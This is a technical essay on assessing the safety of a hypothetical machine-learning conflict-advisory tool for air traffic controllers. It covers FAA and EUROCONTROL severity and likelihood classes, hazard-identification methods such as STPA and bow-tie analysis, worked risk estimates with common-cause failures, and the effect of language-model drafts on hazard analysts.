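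One of EUROCONTROL's reasons is risk compensation, the idea that people behave less cautiously when they feel better protected. Researchers dispute how general this effect is, but for an assessment it is enough that controllers might credibly behave this way under pressure. EUROCONTROL also worried that demand for more capacity would lead providers to misuse safety nets, and recommended recording and analysing cases in which controllers relied on them to keep aircraft apart.

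The document's policy allows a safety net to be part of a combination of measures, but its explanatory text says at one point that nets should not be a means of mitigation at all. The policy also lets a provider include the effect of nets when it measures the safety it has actually achieved. The most workable reading is that a design must be acceptable without a safety net, which can then improve it further. EUROCONTROL wrote the document for European regulations that the EU has since replaced, so a safety assessment can use the principle but should not cite it as a current legal requirement.

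Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets … is Wrong*, objected to an earlier, stricter policy that required providers to meet their safety target without counting safety nets. Brooker argued that this requirement did not follow rationally from the target and from hazard analysis, and that it would hold back safety improvements. The objection is serious because, according to EUROCONTROL's *Safety Nets* (2017), well-run nets reduce risk by up to a factor of ten, and a provider that cannot count a net toward its target has less reason to invest in one.

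But the benefit depends on controllers working as if the net were not there. Suppose a net catches nine of every ten conflicts that controllers miss, which cuts the risk by a factor of ten. If controllers then relax and miss twice as many, the reduction falls to a factor of five. That is still a large improvement, so managers may see no problem in the accident figures. But if the net fails, the risk is twice what it was before anyone installed it.

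The conflict adviser helps controllers plan ordinary separation several minutes ahead, so unlike the older two-minute alarm, it is not a safety net. The project team therefore cannot argue that the adviser's mistakes are acceptable merely because the alarm will catch them.

EUROCONTROL advises against counting the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment as protection when a ground-based safety net fails. The equipment works independently of ground equipment, but it relies on other aircraft's transponders, so a wrong reported altitude could make its output wrong too.

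### Three scales of influence

How much the baseline declines depends partly on how strongly the tool influences the operator's decisions. Three published scales help grade this influence, though they measure different things.

EASA's levels describe how a person and an AI system divide the work. At Level 1, the system gives the person information (1A) or helps them choose an action (1B). A tool that only displays advice stays at this level, however urgent the advice is. From Level 2 up, the system carries out tasks itself, under a person's direction at Level 2A and with some authority of its own at Level 2B. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be present only remotely or not at all. A person can still step in if necessary at Level 3A, but not at Level 3B.

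The software control categories in MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the US military safety standard, depend more on whether anyone can stop a software error from causing harm. They run from 5 (no safety impact) to 1 (autonomous control with no chance to intervene). Category 4 covers safety-related information that influences decisions but does not require the operator to act to avoid an accident. Category 3 includes information used for critical decisions when several independent safeguards are in place.

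Category 2 covers software that controls equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. It also covers displays that require an operator to take a predetermined action immediately to prevent an accident. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the standard calls for the same rigour in Category 2 as in Category 1. The Department of Defense amended the standard in 2023, so developers should check which edition their contract cites.

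The Boeing's collision-avoidance display at Überlingen shows why a display can rank so high. About two seconds after it instructed the crew to descend, they switched off the autopilot and began pushing the control column forward. The crew carried out the action themselves, as the procedure required, but had no time to check the advice against another source. A machine-learning version would probably still be Level 1B on EASA's scale, but it would fit Category 2 on the military one.

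A different approach rates risk by combining the tool's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adapts it from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. "System influence" is the weight given to the tool's output relative to other evidence. "Decision consequence" covers the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it causes harm. Risk is high when both are high. The paper puts a bank's loan-approval model in this category even though a loan officer makes the final decision.

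Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate their proposed scheme with three scenarios, one of which shows how easily people can confuse influence with consequence. They rate an appointment-scheduling system's influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions. Yet the system runs largely on its own, so its output carries nearly all the weight in the decisions it makes. The fact that its errors are mild should count toward consequence, not influence. A project team could make a similar mistake by rating the conflict adviser's influence as low because the controller is legally responsible.

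| Scale | What it grades | Likely result for the conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EASA levels | Division of work and authority between person and AI | 1B, because it suggests actions and carries out none |
| MIL-STD-882E categories | The chance to stop an error before it causes harm | 3 if the independent safeguards are real; closer to 2 if controllers have to act at once |
| Influence and consequence | Weight of the output, and harm from a wrong decision | High consequence; medium or high influence, depending on whether controllers form their own solution first |

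The team can settle the EASA level early because it follows from the tool's design. The other two results depend on how controllers work with the tool, so the team should treat them as provisional until it has watched controllers using it.

### Where the claim holds

Some tools only add to human control, and assessing them as if they were autopilots wastes effort that riskier systems need. It can also delay a useful tool, leaving operators without its protection for longer.

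The FAA's severity examples include two failures of this kind, both rated Minimal. When the lights that help pilots judge their descent to a runway fail on a clear night, pilots land visually without them. When a radio navigation aid fails en route, they switch to another method. In both cases, pilots have an alternative they know how to use and enough time to use it.

The same can be true of a learned tool. Suppose a program marks flight plans that may contain typing errors, while staff still check every plan in full and have hours to correct it. If the program stops, they lose some convenience, and a false mark takes them a minute to deal with. The team could reasonably propose a short assessment. The team would still need some evidence that staff keep checking the unmarked plans, and could get it by planting a few errors and counting how many staff find.

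The claim may also hold for some failures but not others. A visible outage of the conflict adviser in light traffic may have little effect, so the team can analyse it briefly. An outage in heavy traffic or a wrong suggestion needs a fuller analysis.

### A checklist for the conflict adviser

The answers below describe the invented adviser shortly before it enters service. Several could change within a year, so the team should ask the questions again once controllers are used to the tool.

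| Question | Answer for the conflict adviser | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators still make every earlier check? | The procedure requires it | Observe whether they do so after several months |
| Are staffing and traffic limits unchanged? | Yes, at launch | Treat any later change as a new proposal to assess |
| Will operators know at once that the tool has failed? | Not always; a frozen tool looks like one that has found no conflicts | Show the tool's status and the age of its data |
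| Can they still do the work unaided? | Yes, because they did it until now | Schedule regular practice without the tool |
| If the tool misses something, is there enough time left? | Perhaps only the two minutes that the older alarm gives | Test this in heavy traffic |
| Does any check use independent data? | The alarm and the controller's display share the tool's surveillance tracks | Find another source, such as asking pilots to confirm their altitude |
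| Could one event remove the tool and other protection together? | Yes, during maintenance | Assess the combined loss and brief controllers on it |
| Is wrong output as harmless as no output? | No; a wrong heading can create a conflict | Analyse it as a separate hazard |

Given these answers, the team cannot claim that the adviser as a whole only adds to human control. It could make a narrower claim: *If the adviser visibly stops while traffic is within the limit from before it was introduced, and all other systems and staff are available, controllers can keep aircraft apart as they did before.* Trials with the adviser switched off could test that claim.

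## Identifying hazards and classing their severity

If the conflict adviser visibly stops working, controllers can probably cope as long as they could already handle the traffic without it. The assessment team still has to find the other ways the tool could lead to harm and decide how severe each would be. The team describes the operation, lists the tool's functions, asks how each could go wrong, traces the effect through the controller to the aircraft, and then classes the severity of that effect. A team that starts with failures instead is likely to list broken components, but some of the adviser's worst hazards can occur without a broken component.

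### Describing the operation and its conditions

The FAA asks for a correct and complete system description, and advises teams to include any element they are unsure about. EUROCONTROL's *Functional Hazard Assessment* adds that the description should state boundaries of place, use and time. For the adviser, these could be one en-route sector, normal staffing, and the first year of service, while controllers still remember how to work without the tool.

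The team also has to choose the system states in which to examine each hazard. The FAA looks for the state that most exposes the hazard while staying within the documented assumptions. The team can start with two states, light and heavy traffic. In light traffic, the controller has up to five aircraft and has time to study each suggestion. In heavy traffic, the controller has ten to twelve aircraft, the most a controller can safely handle unaided, and less than half a minute for each suggestion.

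In both states, the team assumes that the radios, the surveillance tracks and the older two-minute alarm are working. It must write these assumptions down. It cannot also assume that controllers will check every suggestion, because the FAA's definition of an assumption excludes desired outcomes and mitigations.

### From functions to hazards

In a functional hazard assessment, the team starts with what a system does, before considering which equipment or person does it. For each function and combination of functions, the team identifies the hazards, their effects on the operation and how severe those effects are. It then sets a safety objective for each hazard, which is the highest frequency at which the hazard is allowed to occur.

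The adviser has five functions. It predicts paths, detects conflicts, proposes solutions, shows each solution beside the right aircraft, and indicates whether it is working. The team asks whether the output of each function could be missing, wrong, late, attached to the wrong aircraft, or present when nobody needs it. The team also considers combinations of failures. If path prediction stops and the status indicator also fails, the tool appears to the controller to be working and to have found no conflicts.

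The wording of a hazard can change its class. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Functional Hazard Assessment* includes a system that warns tower controllers when an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway where it should not be. The airport is busy and the visibility poor. On a scale where 1 is the most severe class and 5 the least, the ratings are:

- 4 if the warnings stop and the controllers know it, because they become more vigilant and reduce traffic
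- 3 if the warnings stop and nobody notices
- 2 if an aircraft or vehicle is actually on the runway and the system misses it, because there is little time left to react
- 5 for a false alarm

"The warning function fails" could therefore belong in any of these classes. A usable entry has to state what the controller knows and what the traffic is doing, and it has to be just as specific about timing. In another example, one control centre sends another an electronic message about an approaching aircraft. If the message is late but controllers still have time to coordinate by telephone, the class is 4. If they don't have time, the aircraft arrives without coordination and the class is 3.

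### Hazards without a failed function

A functional search can miss cases in which the system works as designed but the operator misunderstands it. EUROCONTROL calls hazards that are hard to find this way "unimaginable". Its examples include a controller who relies too much on an alerting system that works well.

Automation surprise, in which a tool behaves differently from what its operator expects, can arise in the same way. For example, after flight MH370's transponder went silent on 8 March 2014, controllers in Kuala Lumpur and Ho Chi Minh City believed for about two hours that the flight was continuing, because the airline had given them positions from its flight tracker. The tracker was only projecting where the aircraft should have been.

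*Safety Assessment 2030* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2024), written mainly at the Swedish air navigation provider LFV, reviewed 17 existing methods and found that 15 gave no explicit help in identifying automation surprise. Most of the methods treat a hazard as an event that either happens or does not, in a chain of causes and effects, whereas a mistaken expectation can develop gradually, go unnoticed for hours and lead to many different actions. Analysts can still enter a mistaken expectation as a hazard under any of the methods, but with those 15 they have to think of it themselves.

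It is less clear how much this gap matters today. Meyer and colleagues also surveyed 48 en-route controllers in Malmö and Stockholm, who reported surprises, most often because of a system malfunction. None of the surprises had contributed to a loss of separation. However, the controllers' tools mostly gathered and analysed information. A tool that recommends actions can surprise people in more ways, for example by proposing a safe turn that disrupts the controller's plan for three other aircraft.

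To find such hazards, Meyer and colleagues propose listing the cues that operators use for safety-critical decisions and attaching a "corruption mode" to each, such as "too late", "too small" or "too similar". One of the adviser's cues is the absence of any marked pair. Applying "too similar" to this cue identifies the hazard that a frozen tool looks the same as a quiet sector.

The researchers tried this with two en-route controllers and an AI assistant for resolving conflicts. They reported that the method worked well, although identifying the relevant cues was hard. Two controllers are too few to show that it finds more than an ordinary workshop would. In a second trial, on remote towers, controllers struggled to say what they expected of their equipment. The researchers suspect the controllers had used it too long to notice their own expectations. If so, the adviser's team should hold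 its workshop before launch, after a demonstration, while the tool is still unfamiliar.

### Tracing control and feedback

The two exceptions in the Swedish review were the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models how ordinary variations in people's and machines' work can combine into a hazard, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts draw the operation as a set of control loops. In each loop, someone or something gives commands, receives feedback, and works from assumptions about the process being controlled. The analysts then ask when a command would be unsafe and which assumptions or feedback could lead to that command.

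The adviser cannot command an aircraft, so the important command is the controller's spoken instruction. It can be unsafe in four ways:

- **The controller does not give a necessary instruction**, having taken an unmarked pair to be a safe pair.
- **The controller gives an instruction that creates a conflict**, because the suggestion did not account for an aircraft whose flight plan was missing.
- **The controller gives the right instruction too late**, after waiting for the tool to propose something.
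- **The controller leaves an aircraft on its new heading for too long.** The tool removes the pair from the display once it has solved the conflict, so nothing reminds the controller to send the aircraft back to its route.

A functional assessment could easily miss the last of these, since every function has worked. STPA suits advisory tools because it treats the operator's beliefs as part of the system. But it does not grade severity or likelihood, and it can produce more scenarios than a panel has time to discuss. It also covers only what is in the diagram, so if the diagram omits the managers who set traffic limits, the analysts are unlikely to find the hazard of a raised limit.

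### Drawing the barriers

A bow-tie diagram shows the controls between a cause and an accident. The "top event" at its centre is the moment when people lose control of a danger. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. Controls appear along the lines on both sides, with notes on what could weaken them. Bow-tie users use "hazard" to mean the underlying source of danger, such as aircraft sharing airspace, so their top event is closer to what most assessors call a hazard.

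For the adviser, the top event could be "the controller issues an unsafe instruction based on a suggestion". The older alarm would then be one of the controls on the right of the bow-tie diagram. The diagram makes missing controls easy to see, but it can also make controls look more independent than they are. For example, it may show the adviser and the alarm as two separate barriers, even though a wrong altitude report can defeat both.

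The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which 21 members of a European research project tested bow-tie analysis on highly automated uses. They concluded that it was not appropriate for higher levels of automation, because it represents simple chains of cause and effect well but handles learning systems and human-machine interaction poorly. They reached this judgement in discussion and did not count the hazards that each method found. The adviser has a low level of automation, but the objection about interaction still applies to it, because a bow-tie has no natural way to represent a controller who checks less as the tool improves.

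It makes sense to build the hazard table from the adviser's functions, use STPA to look for missing rows, and draw bow-tie diagrams only for the most severe hazards, mainly to explain those hazards to managers.

### Adding the operating domain to the table

Teams often use another method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list each part's possible failures and trace the effects. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically because of its design, and a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The SafeTeam Consortium nevertheless suggests using FMEA to imagine when a model might make wrong predictions. The two views are compatible if teams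 use FMEA only to raise questions and do not treat the model as a part with a known failure rate.

Khlaaf proposes adding fields to the hazard table to describe the operating domain: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem enters, protected characteristics such as race, and assets. Assessors must consider every field for every hazard, even where they see no risk. One sample entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresented some groups. The fields connect that gap to an event (someone uses the classifier on darker skin) and an effect (it misses a cancer).

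Khlaaf designed the categories partly for general-purpose models, so some fit the adviser badly. The adviser's application never changes, for example, and a patient's race has no obvious counterpart in a radar track. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories, and the adviser's team could use weather, traffic pattern, aircraft type, military activity, data quality and the controller's experience. The team could then narrow "unsafe advice" to "unsafe advice when storms have pushed traffic off its usual routes", which it can test. The categories do not show how likely the hazard is, and Khlaaf leaves that problem open.

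### The severity classes

The FAA sorts effects into five classes. EUROCONTROL's *Severity Classification Scheme* also has five, with the same numbering, but assessors arrive at them differently.

| FAA class | Test | Typical case in the air | EUROCONTROL class with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Minimal | Unintended, with little or no effect on services and no immediate safety consequence | A conflict arises with no immediate threat of collision | No immediate effect on safety |
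| 4 Minor | Someone must act, but has ample time or distance | Aircraft come closer than normal but stay more than 500 feet apart | Significant incident |
| 3 Major | An accident could follow if nobody acts, but a timely response keeps it from becoming imminent | Aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart | Major incident |
| 2 Hazardous | There is little or no time to react and an accident is imminent, or an accident happens without death or substantial damage to the airframe | Aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart | Serious incident |
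| 1 Catastrophic | An accident kills at least one person | Fatal mid-air collision | Accident |

These distances are far smaller than the five nautical miles that en-route controllers must keep between aircraft. Two aircraft three miles apart at the same level have lost the required separation, yet the effect may be only Minor if everyone has time to respond. The definitions also have a small gap, because an accident that wrecks an aircraft but kills nobody meets the test for neither Hazardous nor Catastrophic. Some of the FAA's worked examples class it as Catastrophic, which is the safer reading.

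The FAA's classes depend mostly on how close people come to an accident. Under the EUROCONTROL scheme, assessors also consider how far controllers can still provide a safe service, how many aircraft are exposed and for how long, and how easily people can notice the problem and recover. The same hazard often falls into different classes on different indicators. The guidance is to start with the most severe class, record the others, and treat the scheme as an aid to judgement. If assessors disagree, they should record each view, because the disagreement often comes from unstated assumptions.

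The FAA and EUROCONTROL can class similar hazards very differently in their examples. The FAA classes wrong identification of aircraft on the ground as Minor, while EUROCONTROL puts swapped identities in class 2, which is two classes more severe. Much of the difference probably arises because EUROCONTROL assumes poor visibility, heavy traffic and the worst credible case, while the FAA offers a starting point for all conditions. A team should therefore check the conditions behind an example before copying its class.

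### Which effects are credible

When assessors class the severity of a hazard in air traffic control, they consider only effects that are credible within the system's 30-year life. Almost any failure could end in a collision if enough other things went wrong, so classing hazards by their worst imaginable result would make nearly all of them Catastrophic and the table useless for setting priorities. The FAA suggests judging whether an effect is credible by checking what happened after similar changes, looking for data, and working out how many protections would have to fail together.

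This test lets some judgement about rarity into the severity rating, although the FAA has teams set severity first so that rarity does not lower a risk's rating twice. The 30-year test also can't exclude every effect expected less than once in 30 years, because the FAA's lowest likelihood class covers such effects. In a doubtful case, it is better to keep the effect in the table and account for its rarity in the likelihood estimate, because nobody is likely to analyse an effect again once a panel has removed it as not credible.

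Credibility also depends on which controls already exist. The adviser's planned training course and status light can't affect its first ratings, because they are still safety requirements. The older alarm, the pilot's readback and the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system can affect the ratings, but only for hazards they reduce. For example, a readback shows that the pilot heard the instruction correctly, but it won't reveal that the controller addressed the wrong aircraft, because that aircraft's pilot will also read the instruction back correctly.

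The alarm usually gives two minutes' warning, but an instruction can create a conflict that leaves less time. Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If a turn puts them on such a course when they are 20 miles apart, they will be within five miles of each other in less than a minute. The alarm therefore protects better when the adviser misses a conflict than when the adviser creates one.

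### The conflict adviser's hazard table

The severity classes below are initial ratings for the hypothetical tool. They assume normal staffing, accurate altitude reports and the traffic limit that applied before the tool came into use.

| Hazard | Effect through the controller | Conditions to examine | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output, and the controller knows | The controller returns to searching unaided | Maintenance, traffic volume | Minimal | Minor |
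| Missed conflict | The controller takes an unmarked pair to be safe and acts late | Missing flight plans, unusual climb rates | Minor | Major |
| Unsafe but plausible advice | The controller issues an instruction that creates a conflict | Storms, military activity, rare routes | Major | Hazardous and Catastrophic |
| Advice for the wrong aircraft | The original conflict remains and another aircraft leaves its expected path | Similar call signs, overlapping labels | Major | Hazardous and Catastrophic |
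| Late advice, with more than two minutes left | The controller has less time to compare solutions | Slow data links, sudden manoeuvres | Minimal | Minor |
| Nuisance advice | The controller spends time on it or issues an unnecessary instruction | Sector edges, military areas | Minimal | Minor |

If the tool gives **no output** in light traffic, the controller can still find conflicts without it. In heavy traffic, the sudden extra work may allow aircraft to come closer together than normal, but the alarm still works and there should be ample time to act. If nobody notices that the tool has stopped, the hazard belongs in the next row.

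If the tool misses a conflict when five aircraft are on the display, the controller will probably see it unaided, and if not, the alarm leaves time for a calm correction. In heavy traffic, the alarm may be the first warning and may come while the controller is talking to someone else. A crew might then have to manoeuvre promptly, which matches the FAA's Major rating for lost alerts.

**Unsafe but plausible advice.** Controllers already watch whether an aircraft responds to an instruction as intended. In light traffic, they have time to notice and correct the mistake, but the crew may still have to act promptly, so the effect is Major. In heavy traffic, the controller may have moved on to another problem, and the alarm may give less than a minute's warning. A near collision is then credible, so the effect is Hazardous.

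The panel also has to decide whether a fatal collision is credible. The controller, the alarm, the on-board equipment and the crew would all have to fail to prevent it. Much of this happened at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of their on-board equipment. A mistaken instruction can therefore create the danger and also weaken the last protection against it. The table includes a Catastrophic effect alongside the Hazardous one for this reason, and the team will have to estimate the likelihood of each separately.

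**Advice for the wrong aircraft.** The classes are the same because the result is again an instruction that sends an aircraft somewhere unsafe. The FAA's starting point for wrong identification in the air is Major. Heavy traffic is a reason to choose a higher class, because the controller believes the first conflict is solved while a second may be forming.

The two-minute limit separates late advice from a missed conflict. A suggestion that appears after the alarm has sounded is of little use, so the team should treat it as a missed conflict. A suggestion that was correct when the tool calculated it but has since become unsafe belongs under unsafe advice.

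**Nuisance advice.** The FAA and EUROCONTROL both give false alarms their mildest class. The adviser's rating is one class higher in heavy traffic because a useless suggestion can lead to a real instruction, and each extra turn adds work. Repeated nuisance output could also lead people to switch the tool off, as happened on Guam. The team should record switching off as a cause of "no output" and leave the severity of a single useless suggestion unchanged.

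Two situations need their own rows because the table's assumptions don't hold for them. The first is an aircraft reporting the wrong altitude, which may make the adviser, the alarm and the controller's display all wrong together, and possibly the on-board equipment too. The panel would need a good reason to rate that below Catastrophic. The second is night-time maintenance with one controller on duty. The Überlingen collision happened under those conditions in light traffic, so the mild ratings in the light-traffic column cannot apply to them.

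### How much operator recovery may lower the class

People who build advisory tools often argue that a tool's mistakes deserve a less severe class because the operator will catch them. This is reasonable, since controllers do catch many mistakes. The FAA tells teams to take existing controls into account, and EUROCONTROL gives milder classes to failures that people can easily notice. A severity table that ignored the operator's ability to recover would give an obvious fault the same class as a hidden one.

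Controllers' skill at noticing their own errors may not carry over to plausible suggestions from a machine. A team might also count the controllers' catches twice. For example, if controllers catch nine in ten unsafe suggestions, the team might lower the severity class from Hazardous to Minor because controllers usually notice, and then divide the likelihood by ten for the same reason.

According to a note in the *Severity Classification Scheme*, assessors should use the indicator for how easily people detect a problem only when they are looking for a hazard's single worst credible effect, and leave it out when they consider all of the hazard's effects. The FAA's method requires every credible effect to have its own severity, so the indicator does not apply. Under that method, two aircraft passing 80 feet apart is a Hazardous effect however good controllers usually are at preventing it. Their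 skill determines how often the near miss happens and how often the result is milder, so it belongs in the likelihood estimate.

Recovery can still affect the severity column if it makes the worst effect no longer credible, but that requires evidence from a control already in use. The light-traffic ratings for unsafe advice and advice for the wrong aircraft depend on recovery, because they assume that controllers notice an aircraft going the wrong way. Controllers already do this, but they developed the practice with instructions they devised themselves. Both ratings should therefore stay provisional until trials show that the practice also works with the adviser's suggestions.

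### Whether language models help the analyst

A language model can draft a hazard table in minutes, with useful but uneven results so far. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several earlier tests. In one, 64% of the models' answers contained useful information. In another, on industrial processes, only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios made sense. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. Newer models probably do better, so these figures are a poor guide to what a team would get today.

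Siddique's main concern is how the draft affects the analyst, even when everything in it is correct. An analyst who starts from a machine-generated list may accept its categories, spend most of the available time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it omits. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also shorten the schedule. Siddique calls the combined effect a "competence shadow" and models it with a simple calculation.

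Suppose that an analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a language model finds 65%. Siddique assumes that the four effects individually reduce the analyst's ability to 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of normal, which together reduce it to about 10%. An analyst reviewing the model's draft then finds only about 9% of the hazards that the model missed, so the final table contains 68% of the total, less than the analyst would have found alone. If the analyst finishes a table first and then asks the model for gaps, the final table contains 90%.

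These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. Siddique calculates that three analysts and a model working independently would find 88%, but the same formula gives almost exactly 88% for the three analysts alone, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra people. Siddique also cites better evidence for the general worry, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

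The dispute therefore depends largely on how good the model is. By Siddique's formula, reviewing a model's draft would be as good as working alone if the model found about 84% of the hazards. (The paper gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula.) If the model found 90%, reviewing its draft would be better than working alone, even with all four effects included. But a team cannot check whether its model is that good, because nobody has a complete list of a new tool's hazards to compare against.

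If the team does its own analysis first, the model can then add rows without having shaped the original search, although the team loses some of the time it hoped to save. The adviser's panel could complete its table, give a model the system description and the table, and ask what is missing. It should also record who or what proposed each row. Siddique points out that a table produced by careful independent thought can look identical to a lightly edited machine draft, and without that record a reviewer cannot tell them apart.

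## Estimating likelihood and deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The conflict adviser's hazard table gives the severity of each effect but not its likelihood, and a panel needs both to decide whether the tool may enter service. The FAA distinguishes likelihood, an estimate of how often an effect will occur, from frequency, how often people have observed it. A new tool has no service record, so its panel must rely on estimates. The FAA warns that even when a record exists, the panel should not argue that something will not happen because it never has. Staff may not have reported every incident, or the conditions that lead to the worst outcome may not yet have occurred at the facility.

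### The likelihood classes

| Class | Expected rate per operation, flight hour or operational hour | Calendar version, for changes to a whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | At least once a week |
| B Probable | Below 1 in 1,000, down to 1 in 100,000 | Less than once a week, at least once in three months |
| C Remote | Below 1 in 100,000, down to 1 in 10 million | Less than once in three months, at least once in three years |
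| D Extremely remote | Below 1 in 10 million, down to 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in three years, at least once in 30 years |
| E Extremely improbable | Below 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in 30 years |

The team calculates the rate by dividing the expected number of occurrences by the number of operations or hours that the change affects. Counting traffic at centres that don't have the tool would make the rate look lower than it is. The FAA uses operational hours for new or modified systems.

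The same effect can fall into very different categories in the two columns. According to a 2023 FAA order on risks that cross the agency's branches, US airlines flew about 18 million hours a year between 2009 and 2018. An effect that occurred 100 times a year in that traffic would be Remote by rate (about six per million flight hours) but Frequent by the calendar (about twice a week). The calendar column applies only to a change that affects every operation in a domain, such as all en-route traffic, so a team introducing the adviser at one centre cannot use it.

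The 2023 order also has its own scale, with seven likelihood classes and different severity definitions. In the order, "Remote" means between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million flight hours, which is Extremely Remote in the manual. A single death without the loss of an aircraft is Hazardous under the order and Catastrophic under the manual. An assessment should therefore state which scale it uses. The manual's scale applies when the air traffic branch alone accepts the risk, which the adviser's team can assume here.

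### From two classes to a risk level

The cells below come from the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2016). The 2026 edition keeps the classes and the split cell in the last corner, but a team should check the other cells against the current chart before relying on them.

| | Minimal | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| B Probable | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
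| C Remote | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| D Extremely remote | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| E Extremely improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium or High |

A Major effect expected once in a million hours is Remote, so its risk is medium. If the team expects the same effect once in 50,000 hours, it is Probable and the risk is high.

A high-risk change cannot go ahead. Medium risk is acceptable, though the FAA recommends reducing it and requires the organisation to monitor it. Low risk is acceptable without restriction but still needs a monitoring plan.

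The last cell, for a Catastrophic effect that is extremely improbable, is split by how the failure arises. The risk is normally medium, but it is high if the effect results from a common cause failure or a single point failure, meaning the failure of one element that has no backup. The wrong altitude report is an example for the adviser's team, because it could mislead the adviser, the alarm and the controller together. If a fatal collision is a credible result, the risk is high however rare the fault is.

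The panel also has to look at the hazards together, because the FAA treats several medium or low risks as unacceptable if they add up to a high one. In EUROCONTROL's *SAM*, a safety assessment methodology for air navigation systems, assessors similarly consider the aggregated risk after setting an objective for each hazard. For results near a boundary, the 2023 FAA order suggests adding the probability of an effect to the probabilities of all the more severe ones and checking whether the total crosses that boundary.

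### A worked estimate

The figures in this example are invented. A control centre uses the adviser in 20 sectors around the clock, and the tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day. One in 1,000 is unsafe. Controllers act on 10% of the unsafe recommendations (the wrong-advice acceptance rate). Later checks (the controller's monitoring, the older alarm, and the crew with its on-board equipment) miss 1% of the resulting unsafe instructions.

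*1,000 × 1/1,000 × 10% × 1% = 0.001 uncorrected events a day*

That is one event in about 2.7 years. To assign a likelihood class, the team has to convert this to a rate, which depends on which hours it counts. Twenty sectors working 24 hours a day make 480 sector-hours, which gives about two events per million sector-hours, or Remote. If the team treats the adviser as one system running 24 hours a day, the rate is about 42 per million hours, or Probable. For a Major effect, that difference alone would raise the risk from medium to high.

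Sector-hours seem the better unit, since each sector has its own controller exposed to the tool's advice. A team should choose the unit before it sees the result and record the reason.

An uncorrected event can end in several ways, and each needs its own likelihood. Suppose that in 90% of these events the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart (Minor), in 9% they pass 100 to 500 feet apart (Major), in just under 1% they pass within 100 feet (Hazardous), and in one in 10,000 they collide fatally. With these shares, all four effects carry a medium risk. The panel could accept that result if it trusts the multiplication used to calculate the likelihoods.

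### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate is conditional on the events before it. The 1% has to be the share missed among unsafe instructions that a controller has accepted. These may be the hardest to catch, because advice that looked right at first will probably still look right a minute later.

The 2023 FAA order illustrates calculated probabilities with two dice. The chance of a double six is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. If something linked the dice so that they always showed the same number, the chance would be 1 in 6. The adviser and the alarm are partly linked because they share surveillance data.

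Suppose that 10% of the accepted unsafe instructions involve a shared fault that also defeats every later check. The checks then miss all of those cases and 1% of the others:

*10% × 100% + 90% × 1% = 10.9%*

The estimate rises about 11-fold, from 0.001 uncorrected events a day to 0.0109, or one every three months. The table compares the two cases, with rates per billion sector-hours.

| Effect | Rate without shared faults | Risk | Rate with 10% shared faults | Risk |
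|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,900 (Remote) | Medium | 20,000 (Probable) | Medium |
| Major | 190 (Remote) | Medium | 2,000 (Remote) | Medium |
| Hazardous | 21 (Extremely remote) | Medium | 225 (Remote) | High |
| Catastrophic | 0.2 (Extremely improbable) | Medium | 2.3 (Extremely remote) | High |

With the shared faults included, the tool can't enter service until the risk is reduced. Improving the ordinary checks would hardly help. If they missed only 0.1% of the remaining cases instead of 1%, the overall miss rate would fall from 10.9% to 10.1%. Reducing the shared faults from 10% of cases to 1% would lower the overall rate to about 2%.

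Even this may be too optimistic, because a shared fault could also mislead the controller who first considers the advice. If 10% of unsafe recommendations come from such a fault and controllers accept all of them, there would be about 0.1 uncorrected events a day. This is 100 times the original estimate, even though the model gives unsafe advice no more often.

### How much credit the controller's response deserves

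Engineers at chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a similar question for decades. They commonly use layer of protection analysis, in which they multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each independent protection fails. When the protection is an operator responding to an alarm, they usually assume it fails at least one time in ten, however skilled the operator is. Even this assumption normally requires a clear alarm, a defined action, an operator trained in it and enough time to respond, commonly ten minutes or more. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. Assuming a lower failure rate usually requires an alarm system built and maintained as safety equipment and a specific analysis of the operator's task.

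The convention is a useful check on the worked estimate, although it is not an aviation rule. The estimate assumes that controllers reject 90% of unsafe advice, which is the full credit that a process plant would usually allow. A controller in heavy traffic has less than half a minute to consider a suggestion. The task is also arguably harder than responding to an alarm, because plausible bad advice can draw attention away from a problem rather than to it.

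The estimate also credits the same controller twice, once for rejecting the advice and again for noticing the mistake later. The alarm doesn't fully solve this, since it works only if that controller responds. If every later check depended on the controller, a strict analyst would give those checks no further credit, and the estimate would be 0.1 events a day. The crew and the on-board equipment provide some separate protection, so the right figure is probably lower. To justify the 1%, the team has to show how much each check contributes to it.

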